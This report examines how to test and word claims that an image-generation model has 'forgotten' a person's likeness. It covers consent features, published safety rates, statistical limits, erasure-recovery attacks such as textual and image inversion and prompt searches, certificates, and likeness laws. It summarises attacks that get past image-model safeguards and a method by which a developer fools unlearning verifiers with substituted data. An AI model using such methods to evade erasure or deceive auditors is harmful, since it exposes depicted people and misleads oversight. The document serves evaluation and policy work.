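When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it stopped trying to block all pictures of public figures and let them opt out instead. BGR quotes OpenAI's Joanne Jang as saying that the opt-out list was open to anyone the models could depict, so that the company would not have to decide who was "important enough". OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-4o system card doesn't explain how the service recognises someone on the list in an uploaded photograph, or report a test of the opt-out.

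Google Cloud lists a "Celebrity" filter for its video model Veo, which rejects requests for photorealistic depictions of prominent people and has an allowlist for approved projects. Google Cloud gives no error rates for the filter. Such a filter can recognise a face correctly and still reject a legitimate request. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer posting as Xerost complained that another Google video model had rejected a photograph of an artist who had licensed their likeness for AI video.

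At launch, OpenAI's video app Sora blocked videos of real people except users who had consented through a feature called cameo, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that users could revoke this consent at any time and see every video that included them, even other people's drafts. By then, users could also animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that those people had consented. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026.

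A tester can check revocation directly by withdrawing permission and seeing whether other users can still make new videos. Declarations are harder to check because the person in the photograph takes no part in them. Google avoids this problem in its Vids editor by restricting each personal avatar to the account holder's own likeness. To make an avatar in the Gemini app, users record their face and voice, move their head and read out numbers, according to Android Authority. A test of this kind of enrolment should measure how often the system accepts an impostor and how often it rejects the right person.

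Consenting to appear is different from consenting to every use. The programmer Simon Willison relays that Katie Notopoulos let anyone on Sora use her cameo, then found that a stranger had made a fetish video in which she appeared pregnant. A test that counted only unauthorised likenesses would have missed this video because she had authorised the use of her likeness.

### What developers have published

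None of these OpenAI documents gives a separate miss rate for depicting people without their consent. The closest figures mix likeness with other content:

| Service | What the test covered | Missed | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | Erotic content, human-written tests | 2.1% | 364 examples |
| Sora 2 | Sexual content using a likeness | 1.6% | Not given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, standard mode | All forbidden images produced | 3.9% | 27 of 685 |
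| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode | All forbidden images produced | 12.5% | 58 of 464 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (Sunburst model) | "Other" hostile prompts, including fake depictions of real people | 1.64% | Not given |

A safety rate depends heavily on its denominator. In thinking mode, ChatGPT Images 2.0 produced a safe outcome in 99.2% of 6,944 attempts, mainly because the model rarely made a forbidden image. When it did make one, the safeguards missed it one time in eight. The Sora figure measures how often filters stopped sexual content, so it doesn't show how often the service blocked an ordinary video of someone who had not consented.

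Stricter safeguards can also block more legitimate requests. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o with prompts from outside testers, letting the chat model refuse requests cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised false refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI says only that these tests drew on thousands of conversations.

Other developers publish less. Google DeepMind's cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and its *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), list kinds of safety testing but give no likeness results. Google did restrict Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in a video. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) lists depictions of public figures as a risk but reports only that safety was "broadly consistent" with the previous version.

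xAI does not appear to have published a system card for its image model. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out a ban on such images and a process for removing them. In January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company announced measures to stop its chatbot Grok editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. That promise is narrower than the photo claim, because it doesn't cover other new pictures of the same people.

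Tests of a service also need repeating after each update. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for example, OpenAI ran the same prompts on the old and new versions and compared the cases where the outcomes differed. The overall share of unsafe images that reached the user was 1.09% for the new Sunburst model and 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI notes that the findings apply only to that fixed set of prompts and the safeguards in place at the time. A tester repeating a likeness test should reuse the old photographs for comparison and add new ones, in case the developer has tuned the filters to the old set.

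## What level of assurance the tests can support

Several of the tests described so far produced few or no recoveries. How much assurance this gives depends partly on how many images the tester generated, but even more on whether people who want the likeness will choose their inputs the way the tester did.

### What zero recoveries rule out

Suppose a tester generates $n$ images from an erased model and the judge finds the target person in none of them. If the true recovery rate is $p$ and the images are independent of each other, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

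$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n test images shows the person, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of likenesses is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 50 such clean images the limit is 5.8%, and with 250 it is 1.2%. If users typed the person's name a million times, a rate of 1.2% would produce 12,000 likenesses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean images.

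The judge's misses raise these limits. A judge that misses 10% of true likenesses flags only 90% of them, so the tester has to divide each limit by 0.9. The limits become 6.5% for 50 images and 1.3% for 250, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3.3 million images. The 10% is also an estimate. If the judge missed five of 50 known likenesses, its real miss rate could be as high as 20%, which would raise the limit for 50 images to 7.3%.

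Images from the same prompt may not be independent. If the 250 images come from five prompts, with 50 images each, and the result depends entirely on the wording, the tester has run only five independent trials. The upper limit on the share of similar prompts that would produce the person is then $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. Generating one image from each of 250 different prompts would take the same computing time and provide much stronger evidence.

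Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends the 3/n rule but also advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for the effect.

### Why the limit fails against a search

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and someone determined to get the likeness will not choose inputs at random. Stable Diffusion 1.4's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly 118 trillion three-token strings. If 1,000 of those strings brought the face back, a tester would need to try about 350 billion random strings for a 95% chance of hitting one of them. A search that uses the model's weights to improve each guess might find one within minutes.

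The STEREO model with Taylor Swift erased shows how misleading a sample with no likenesses can be. Five prompt searches produced 50 images each, and none showed her. A tester who pooled these results would have reported an upper limit of 1.2% on how often the model depicts her. Image inversion recovered her in 47 of 50 cases. Some of that likeness may have come from the pictures supplied to the search, but the 1.2% limit clearly did not apply to this kind of input.

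Using more queries can also change the result of a single kind of search. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) ran three automated prompt searches against versions of SD-Turbo, a fast model related to Stable Diffusion, that used different methods to suppress sexual content. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% against every suppression method. With 10,000, it was 8% against ESD, 65% against UCE and 60% against TraSCE, which steers the model during generation without retraining it. The rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, and repeated runs differed widely. Results for faces may differ, but a search's recovery rate means little without the number of queries used.

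### The argument from untested inputs

These results suggest a general argument that testing can never establish that a likeness is gone:

1. A tester can try only a limited number of inputs.
2. The model accepts vastly more inputs than anyone could try.
3. Clean results on the tested inputs reveal little about an input that someone has chosen because it behaves differently.
4. People keep finding new kinds of input that behave differently.
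5. So clean results cannot establish that no input produces the likeness.

The first two premises are beyond reasonable dispute. Pictures change gradually as an embedding changes, so a clean result at one point also covers nearby points, and a developer might challenge the third premise for that reason. However, the area covered may be small. In *SuMa*'s experiments, blocking one embedding also disabled similar ones, but a new search found another that still worked. Shi and colleagues accept this limitation in their own audit, where a failure to restore a concept applies only to the signal they injected and the strength they used.

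The fourth premise is a generalisation from a few years of research. Textual inversion defeated the erasure methods of 2023, and image inversion later recovered faces from a method that had withstood textual inversion. Discoveries of new attacks could stop, but a developer would have no way of knowing that they had. The argument therefore refutes an unqualified claim that no input produces the likeness, unless the developer has a mathematical proof or other evidence that doesn't depend on trying inputs.

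Testing cannot establish that a model will never depict a particular person, just as no drug trial can establish that a drug is safe for everyone. Doctors still prescribe drugs because a narrower claim is often enough. Similarly, a developer can test a random sample of prompts of a stated kind to support the claim that such prompts produce the person in fewer than 1% of images. That claim gives no protection against anyone who uses other inputs.

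When a claim rests on a search, the developer can state how hard the testers looked. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, describes a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with better tools may get more out of it. It recommends publishing the test conditions with the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without those details, a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing setup. In a search for a person's face, the details would include the search methods, the number of queries and restarts, the computing time, the photographs used and the search's success rate on the unmodified model.

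How much searching is enough remains unsettled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that there is no clear stopping point. That effort depends on who wants the person's likeness. A harasser with a home computer might give up after a day, while thousands of people can work on a model with public weights for years and share what they find.

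With a negative control, the tester checks whether the target person is easier to recover than a stranger, rather than whether any input can recover the target. A limited test can answer this question because the tester runs the same search for both people. The result is provisional, since a future search might find a difference that today's searches miss.

### Training records

Records of the training data can support the retraining claim and, in practice, the name claim, but not the other three. If the target person did not appear in the data in any form, the model learned nothing about them that an undiscovered input could bring out. The records are of little use for most erased celebrities, whose photographs were certainly in the data.

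Searching the captions for one name can miss photographs that use another spelling, as with Thandiwe Newton, and any caption search misses photographs that don't name the person. The developer therefore needs to compare the person's face with the images. The English-language dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion has 2.3 billion images. If each contained one face and a face-matching program made one false match per million comparisons, people would have to check about 2,300 false matches, which is tedious but possible.

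The developer must also have kept the training images. The datasets behind Stable Diffusion are lists of web addresses and captions, and Verma and colleagues could download only 74% of the images they looked for. An auditor who starts from such a list years later cannot tell what the missing images showed. The records must also cover every part of the system, including a separately trained text encoder, any later fine-tuning, and any training images generated by another model that could depict the person.

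A dishonest developer can mislead an auditor even with accurate records. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways to check that a company has retrained a model without someone's data. In one, the data's owner plants mislabelled examples beforehand and later checks whether the model still repeats the mistakes. In the other, the company hands over a log of the retraining, and a verifier repeats each step to confirm that it gives the recorded weights and uses none of the deleted data.

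The researchers defeated both checks with the same trick. Training processes the data in small batches, and they replaced each deleted example in the original batches with the most similar remaining example that had the same label. The replacements changed the weights in nearly the same way, so the new model kept much of what the original had learned from the deleted data. Every entry in the log was true. These experiments used labelled data rather than image generators, but a developer who wanted to keep a face could similarly substitute overlooked photographs of the person or pictures of a close lookalike.

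The trick depends on choosing which examples go into each batch, so a verifier could prevent it by requiring a random order that the developer doesn't control. The verifier would still have to repeat enough of the training to catch a false log, which takes a lot of computation for a large image model. The verifier would also need to run a face search through the remaining data to find the overlooked photographs.

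These checks can also create a privacy problem. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven ways of removing data from language models and found that none gave users clear evidence of deletion while also meeting the usual standards. It proposes adding a signal that an auditor with internal access can read but ordinary users cannot, because they could use it to learn whose data the company had held. Someone who asks an image company to delete their photographs may want the same protection.

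### Guarantees from mathematics

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but it supports only the exact claim it proves. Researchers call a deletion method certified if they have proved that its results stay within a stated distance of retraining without the data. This distance is $\tau$ in the formula for the never-trained standard. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests such guarantees by calculating a lower bound on the real distance. The bounds were very small for certified methods and often above 50 for uncertified ones. A value of 1 lets one probability be 2.7 times the other, while 50 allows a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which provides no meaningful guarantee. Because the audit calculates only a lower bound, it can show that a method exceeds its stated distance but can't confirm that the method stays within it.

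According to Mansi and colleagues, nobody had applied this kind of certificate to text-to-image models, and it would concern the training data rather than the pictures. They propose a certificate for the pictures instead and calculated it for ten celebrities, including Bill Clinton and Adriana Lima.

Their method starts with 600 prompts for each person and finds a direction in the embedding space that separates prompts naming the person from ordinary ones. It moves each prompt's embedding by random amounts along that direction, near the point where a first classifier stops detecting the person. The erased model generates images from the embeddings that still pass, and a second classifier checks the images. The certified limit is a sum:

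$$B = \hat p_{\text{move}} + \hat p_{\text{image}} + \hat e_1 + \hat e_2 + m$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{move}}$ is the share of moved embeddings in which the first classifier no longer finds the person. To be safe, every such embedding counts as a failure. $\hat p_{\text{image}}$ is the share of generated images in which the second classifier finds the person. $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ are the classifiers' error rates, and $m$ allows for sampling error. Keeping $m$ to four percentage points at 99% confidence requires about 138,000 embeddings and 12,270 images.

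In the paper's worked example, on violent content in an unmodified model, the sum is 26.8% + 15.8% + 13.4% + 13.7% + 4% = 73.7%. The classifiers' errors and the allowance for chance account for 31.1 points of this, so even a model that never produced violence would have a limit of at least 31.1%.

The table shows the certified limits for celebrities alongside the highest average success rate that any prompt search achieved on the same models. The SSD method shrinks the weights most important to a concept, and CoGFD tries to separate a concept's features from those of related concepts. SDXL-Turbo is a larger model than SD-Turbo.

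| Method | SD-Turbo, best search | SD-Turbo, certified limit | SDXL-Turbo, best search | SDXL-Turbo, certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 6.9% | 10.5% | 16.7% | 31.9% |
| ESD | 40.0% | 55.2% | 10.8% | 54.2% |
| MACE | 15.0% | 53.6% | 11.2% | 21.3% |
| SSD | 13.3% | 65.2% | 25.2% | 54.2% |
| UCE | 3.4% | 5.3% | 31.2% | 50.8% |
| CoGFD | 8.6% | 9.5% | 25.5% | 31.7% |

The certificate is useful because it has a stated confidence level and accounts for its judges' errors. But its guarantee is weaker than it appears, because it limits only the average rate over random movements in one direction around 600 prompts, while a searcher needs only one input that works. Across all the kinds of content in the study, a prompt search exceeded the certified limit in four of 36 cases, none of them involving celebrities. The comparison did not include textual inversion or image inversion.

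The classifiers are another weakness. They learned to distinguish prompts and pictures of a celebrity from generic ones, so the image classifier may count any man in a suit as Bill Clinton. The lowest limit, 5.3% for UCE, is also hard to explain. The paper reports accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1% for the two classifiers on SD-Turbo, and errors at those rates alone would put the limit above 12%. The 5.3% can be right only if the classifiers for celebrities were much more accurate.

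Other guarantees depend on assumptions that a searcher can try to break. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes a method that subtracts a concept from the prompt's embedding before the image model uses it, and proves a limit on how much of the concept can remain. The proof assumes that the subtraction leaves nearly the same embedding as a prompt without the concept. An unusual prompt may violate that assumption, and anyone who has the model can skip the subtraction.

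*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces SCORE, a method that minimises the mutual information between a concept and the model's pictures. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero if they are unrelated. SCORE outperformed ESD, UCE and MACE in tests that included celebrities and the FLUX model. But mutual information is an average, so it can be close to zero even if a few rare inputs still produce the face.

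"Verifiable" can also mean only that a method passes a particular test. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) presents AVCE, an erasure method designed around an audit of the model's internal activity. On two versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX, AVCE cut attack success rates by a factor of nearly five compared with the strongest rival. That is substantial progress, but passing an audit is weaker evidence if the developer designed the method to pass it. The tester should also use a search that the developer did not design for.

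### Building a case from several tests

Engineers in fields such as aviation use a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies the idea to AI and sets out an "inability argument" that a system cannot do serious harm. Adapted to a face, its premises would be roughly these:

- The testers have identified the ways in which people might try to get the likeness.
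- The tests represent those ways fairly.
- The model fails to produce the likeness even after further training meant to bring it out.
- That training works on models known to retain a likeness.
- The model will stay this way through any updates.
- The testers are as skilled and persistent as the people who want the likeness.

The third premise cannot hold as it stands, because a capable image model can learn almost any face from photographs. The developer has to replace that premise with the retraining claim. The remaining premises help identify gaps in the evidence. For instance, a developer whose prompt tests produced no likeness of the person, but who ran no positive control, has no evidence for the fourth premise.

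*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that arguments based on evaluations depend on whether the results are valid for the cases tested and whether they hold outside the test. An inaccurate judge makes the results themselves unreliable, and testing only celebrities on one model limits what they show about other people and other models.

A company that relies on filters to block a face needs to show that its model's weights are secure, as well as that the filters work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes a system that cannot cause harm, however people modify it, from one that could cause harm but has restrictions preventing it. The safety argument for the restricted system includes the premise that nobody will steal its weights.

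### How the tests compare

In the table, a model fails a test if the target person appears more often than the controls can explain. For the training records, failure instead means that the search found the person in the data. The compute estimates are rough and depend on the model. On one data-centre graphics processor, Mansi and colleagues needed 114 minutes per concept for Prompting4Debugging, 40 for the MMA search and 25 for their certificate. They report about four seconds for Ring-A-Bell. The image inversion method TINA+ makes up to 25 corrections at each of 45 steps, or up to 1,125 per picture.

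| Test | Claim tested | Access | Cost | What a failure shows | What a pass shows | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the name | Name claim | Black-box | Low | Users can get the likeness by typing the name | The rate is low for similar prompts and settings | False matches, too few different prompts |
| Descriptions and other names | Text claim | Black-box | Low | The erasure does not cover that wording | Little, unless the wording worked on the original model | Wording that never worked |
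| Automated prompt search | Text claim | White-box for the strongest searches | Seconds to hours | Some text produces the likeness | This search found nothing with this effort | Weak search, or a face supplied by the search's pictures |
| Textual inversion | Input claim, for embeddings | White-box | Moderate | Some embedding produces the likeness | This search found no such embedding | Photographs that supply the face |
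| Image inversion | Input claim, for starting noise | White-box | High | Some starting noise reproduces the picture | This search found no such noise | A picture that supplies the face |
| Partial images and added noise | Input claim | White-box | Low | The model can complete or drift into the likeness | It did not do so from these starting points | Visible clues, keeping the best of several images |
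| Signals injected into the network | None directly | White-box | High | The network can still turn the signal into the likeness | This signal did not work at this strength | A signal that supplies the concept |
| Further training on other subjects | Retraining claim | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Moderate | The model had kept the likeness | Similar updates are unlikely to restore it | Unrepresentative training subjects |
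| Training on photographs, compared with strangers | Retraining claim | Weights or a fine-tuning service | High, with one run per person | The target is easier to learn than strangers | The test found no head start | Too few strangers, uneven photographs |
| Requests with a photograph | Photo claim | Black-box | Low | The service will depict the person | The miss rate is low for similar requests until the next update | General refusals that look like recognition |
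| Search of the training records | Retraining claim, with support for the name claim | The developer's data | High | The model trained on the person but may be unable to draw them | The model did not learn the face from this data | Missing records, unnamed photographs |

No single test can replace the others, because the tests rank the erasure methods differently. When Suriyakumar and colleagues trained erased models on other celebrities, UCE was the only one of seven methods that kept its recovery rate below 1%. But UCE did worst of seven methods when Lu and colleagues tested textual inversion on objects and art styles. Its recovery rate was 4.4% with ordinary prompts and 71.2% with textual inversion. The textual inversion rates were 65.9% and 31.8% for the two versions of ESD and 6.3% for STEREO.

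This fits the earlier explanation that UCE disconnects the name from the face but leaves the face in the model, since a search for a new embedding doesn't need the name. A developer could truthfully call UCE the most reliable method available by reporting only the first test, or the least reliable by reporting only the second.

The strongest attack also depends on the erasure method. Xiang and colleagues tried to recover the tench after each method had erased it from a model. The prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk recovered it in 100% of cases with Forget-Me-Not but 2% with AdvUnlearn, while image inversion recovered it in 82% and 80% respectively. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the task-vector method limited textual inversion to 6.2%, but the model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given part of the painting.

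A developer should therefore report the worst result for each claim, not an average over all the tests. Averaging five weak searches with one that works would hide the only result that matters to the person depicted.

### Wording a claim to match the evidence

Statements such as "the model has forgotten this person" imply more than any of these tests can show. The table below grades alternative wording, starting with the claim that is easiest to support. Each grade also needs the evidence for the grades above it, except for the last two, which need only their own.

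| Grade | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ordinary prompts naming this person do not produce a recognisable likeness." | Hundreds of different prompts in the relevant languages, with every known name and every common sampler. A negative control and an upper limit on the rate. |
| 2 | "We found no text prompt that produces a likeness." | Descriptions that worked on the original model, and at least two white-box prompt searches that succeed on it. A stated search effort. |
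| 3 | "With the model's weights, we could recover this person no more easily than a stranger." | Textual inversion, image inversion and added noise, with the same searches on similar-looking strangers. At least one search that the developer did not design for. |
| 4 | "Further training restores this person no more easily than it teaches a stranger." | Training on other subjects, then on photographs of the target and of at least 20 strangers, with measurements throughout. |
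| Separate | "The developer did not train this model on pictures of this person." | A face search of complete records for every part of the system, ideally by an outsider. |
| Separate | "The service refuses requests to depict this person from a photograph." | Miss rates for new photographs of the person, and false refusals for consenting strangers and relatives. |

The statement should also give the model version, the date, the judge and the numbers. A grade 1 claim might read: "In October, we generated 3,000 images from version 2 of the model, using 300 different prompts that named this person. Neither the face-matching program nor two people who know her found a likeness. If the judges miss 10% of likenesses, the average rate across prompts like these is below about 0.1%, although up to 1% of such prompts could behave differently." The 0.1% figure assumes that the images are independent,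 and the 1% figure comes from the number of prompts. The claim lapses when the developer updates the model.

Most published erasure methods have evidence for grade 1 at best. STEREO came close to grade 2 for the three celebrities in Xiang and colleagues' tests. VisualErase's results point towards grade 3, but only for Taylor Swift and without the comparison with strangers. No erasure method appears to have the evidence for grade 4. The grade someone needs depends on the threat they face, and a court or regulator may apply a different standard of proof.

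### Where the evidence comes from

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and concerns celebrities. Results can differ greatly between models. In the experiments by Mansi and colleagues, the best prompt search recovered celebrities erased with UCE in 3.4% of cases on SD-Turbo but 31.2% on SDXL-Turbo. For ESD, the rates were 40.0% on SD-Turbo and 10.8% on SDXL-Turbo. Someone who chose a method based on the SD-Turbo results would have chosen one of the worst for SDXL-Turbo.

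Researchers have run some tests on FLUX and other newer designs, but few of those tests involve faces. Outsiders cannot run the white-box tests on the image models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published any such tests for a named person.

The tests often include very few people. Pham and colleagues erased two actors, and *SuMa* and the TINA+ experiments each used three celebrities. By the same formula that applies to images, a method that passed every test for three randomly chosen people could still fail for up to 63% of others. With 100 people, the limit would be 3%. A developer therefore has to test the model on the person who asked for the removal, however good the method's published results are.

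A private person may be easier or harder to erase from a model than a celebrity. A model trained on only a few pictures of someone probably has much less information to remove than one trained on thousands of pictures of Taylor Swift. But most erasure methods start from the person's name, and a private person's name may not be linked to any face in the model, or may be linked to somebody else's.

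## What the law asks of a claim that a likeness is gone

No law described below requires a developer to prove that a model cannot depict a named person. The laws address related questions, such as whether a model contains personal data, whether someone has published a fake picture, or whether an advertisement is true. Some require developers to produce test results or records, but evidence that helps under one law may be useless under another.

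### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about identifiable living people. It covers a photograph of a recognisable face, but it is less obvious whether it covers the weights of a model trained on that photograph. The answer matters to developers because if a model is anonymous, meaning that nobody can realistically get personal data out of it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and unlawful training should not make its later use unlawful.

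The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, took up the question in December 2024 at Ireland's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects any blanket answer and tells authorities to assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

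- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The EDPB requires each likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no number. This requirement applies to every person whose data was used in training, so erasing one celebrity cannot make a model anonymous if it can still draw a hundred others when given their names. Most people in a large training set probably have too few photographs for the model to learn their faces, but a few famous exceptions are enough to defeat a claim of anonymity.

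Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The relevant factors include the training data and method, how the developer releases the model, what other information a searcher might have, how much time and money the search would take, and how technology is developing. An internal model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods. The developer must also consider people who aren't supposed to have access.

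The EDPB did not write its test with the five claims in mind, but they correspond roughly as follows.

| Claim | How it bears on the EDPB's test |
|---|---|
| Name claim | Covers the most obvious queries and many accidental likenesses, but only for one person |
| Text claim | Addresses the second condition for a service that accepts only text |
| Input claim | Addresses the first condition, because authorities must consider direct access to the model |
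| Retraining claim | Good evidence that the weights hold nothing particular about the person, although further training is not among the attacks that the EDPB lists |
| Photo claim | Mostly outside the test, because the user supplies the face, but the GDPR still applies to the uploaded photograph |

The input claim raises the question of whether the face came from the model or from the searcher. The EDPB's test concerns information from the training data, but its opinion does not explain how to distinguish that from information the searcher supplies. A comparison with strangers would help an authority do so.

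Some models can be shown not to be anonymous without any test. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice, which cannot be anonymous because its purpose is to produce that person's data. The same reasoning should apply to the thousands of downloadable model variants that people have made to depict particular women.

### The records a developer must keep

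The EDPB lists several kinds of attack that a developer might test. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and in attribute inference, the attacker tries to deduce a fact about someone. Other tests check whether the model repeats training data or whether an attacker can reconstruct it. The list also includes "model inversion", which means recovering information about the training data and is different from image inversion.

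Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. The EDPB reaches the same conclusion as the argument from untested inputs. It treats no single item on its list as decisive.

Authorities should also look for records of the sources of the training data, the attackers the developer considered, and the measures taken at each stage. The records should show who ran each test, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. The developer should also have told any company that deploys the model about the remaining risks. A report on one erased face could follow a similar outline.

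These records matter because the developer has to persuade the authority. If the authority cannot confirm from them that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule, even if it has not recovered a face from the model. This is the closest data protection law comes to requiring proof that a likeness is gone. But the developer has to support only its own claim of anonymity, and it can choose not to make that claim and comply with the GDPR instead.

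### Erasure and rectification

If a model contains personal data, Article 17 of the GDPR lets the people concerned demand its erasure in certain cases, for instance if the company processed the data unlawfully. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. Neither right lets a person block all pictures of themselves, and Article 17 has an exception for freedom of expression that could weigh heavily against a politician's request.

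National authorities differ on how these rights apply to a trained model. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, so people can exercise their rights only over the system's inputs and outputs. The paper did not cover image models, and five months later the EDPB declined to treat all models as anonymous. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office accepts in its AI guidance that a model may contain personal data, and that honouring a request may then require retraining or deleting the model.

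France's authority, the CNIL, is more flexible. According to the law firm Hunton, it allows a company to consider the complexity and cost of a request when deciding how to respond. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the company can retrain periodically, so that one new version satisfies many requests, and can require its customers by contract to use only up-to-date versions. If retraining would be disproportionate, the company must apply robust filters or other measures to the system's outputs.

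A person may have to help the company find their data. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* gives the example of supplying an image or a username. If no caption names a private person, a photograph may be the only practical way to search the training set for them.

The evidence a company needs to show compliance depends on its remedy. If it retrains the model, it needs records showing that the new training set leaves the person out. If it adds a filter, it needs the filter's miss rates on new requests. Erasure by changing the weights is harder to classify, because it is neither retraining without the data nor a check on outputs. A developer who offers it as a full answer to an erasure request would need evidence for both the input claim and the retraining claim, since UCE and similar methods can disconnect a name from a face while leaving the face recoverable.

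The CNIL also recommends robust filters around a model to prevent the processing of personal data. Such filters suit a hosted service much better than a public release. The EDPB points out that measures on outputs may reduce the risk from queries without making it harder to extract data from the model directly.

PPC Land reports that the CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to blacklists of people who complained. For an image service, a general rule might be to refuse every photograph of a real person. OpenAI's opt-out list for public figures is closer to a blacklist.

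The right to rectification could matter if a name produces the wrong face. The EDPB recognises that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate, because the model infers it statistically. If an erasure method makes the model generate a stranger's realistic face for someone's name, it may therefore replace a complaint about likeness with one about accuracy. The risk is greater if the stranger is a real person, as in the PIU experiments, because that person could object too.

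### How likeness laws define a likeness

Likeness laws mostly regulate what people do with a picture, rather than what a model can draw. For example, a proposed amendment to Denmark's Copyright Act would prohibit publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of another person's appearance, voice or movements without consent, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The protection would cover foreign nationals and last for 50 years after death.

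Denmark's proposal would give people a legal basis for getting imitations removed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on content moderation, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). It would exempt caricature, satire, parody and pastiche in principle. The draft had a start date of 1 July 2026, but the IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 June.

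The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, including fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither rule depends on which model made the image or whether that model could make another.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, comes closer to regulating models. It makes people liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, has a similar rule for products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. Both fit a model variant trained on one woman's photographs far better than a general image model, which has many other uses. A lawsuit over a general model would probably depend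 more on the model's purpose and marketing than on a recovery rate.

The definitions differ in ways that affect how a tester should count likenesses.

| Law or proposal | Status | What kind of picture counts |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | In force since May 2025 | A fake intimate image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one |
| California's rule on replicas of dead personalities | In force since January 2025 | A highly realistic computer-generated representation, readily identifiable as the person |
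| NO FAKES bill (US) | Reintroduced April 2025 | Much the same as California's definition, but for living people too |
| Denmark's amendment | Still a draft on 1 June 2026 | An imitation realistic enough to risk confusion with the real thing |

All four rules require realism, so they would usually not cover a recognisable cartoon, even though it counts as a likeness when testing a model. A test report that separates photorealistic likenesses from drawings would be useful for both testing and legal purposes.

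A face-matching program can also miss images that the law covers. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a person may be identifiable from a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark, which ArcFace does not use. None of these definitions contains a similarity threshold. A court would ask how a person would see the picture, which is a good reason to report human judgements alongside the program's count.

### The ban on tools that undress people

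The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further than the likeness laws by regulating what a tool can produce. It amends the AI Act to prohibit certain systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and it also covers child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

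A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system intended for this purpose. For a general image service, the prohibition applies only if both of these are true:

1. The system makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

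The recitals, which explain how to read the rule, list data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and limits on use as possible safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways.

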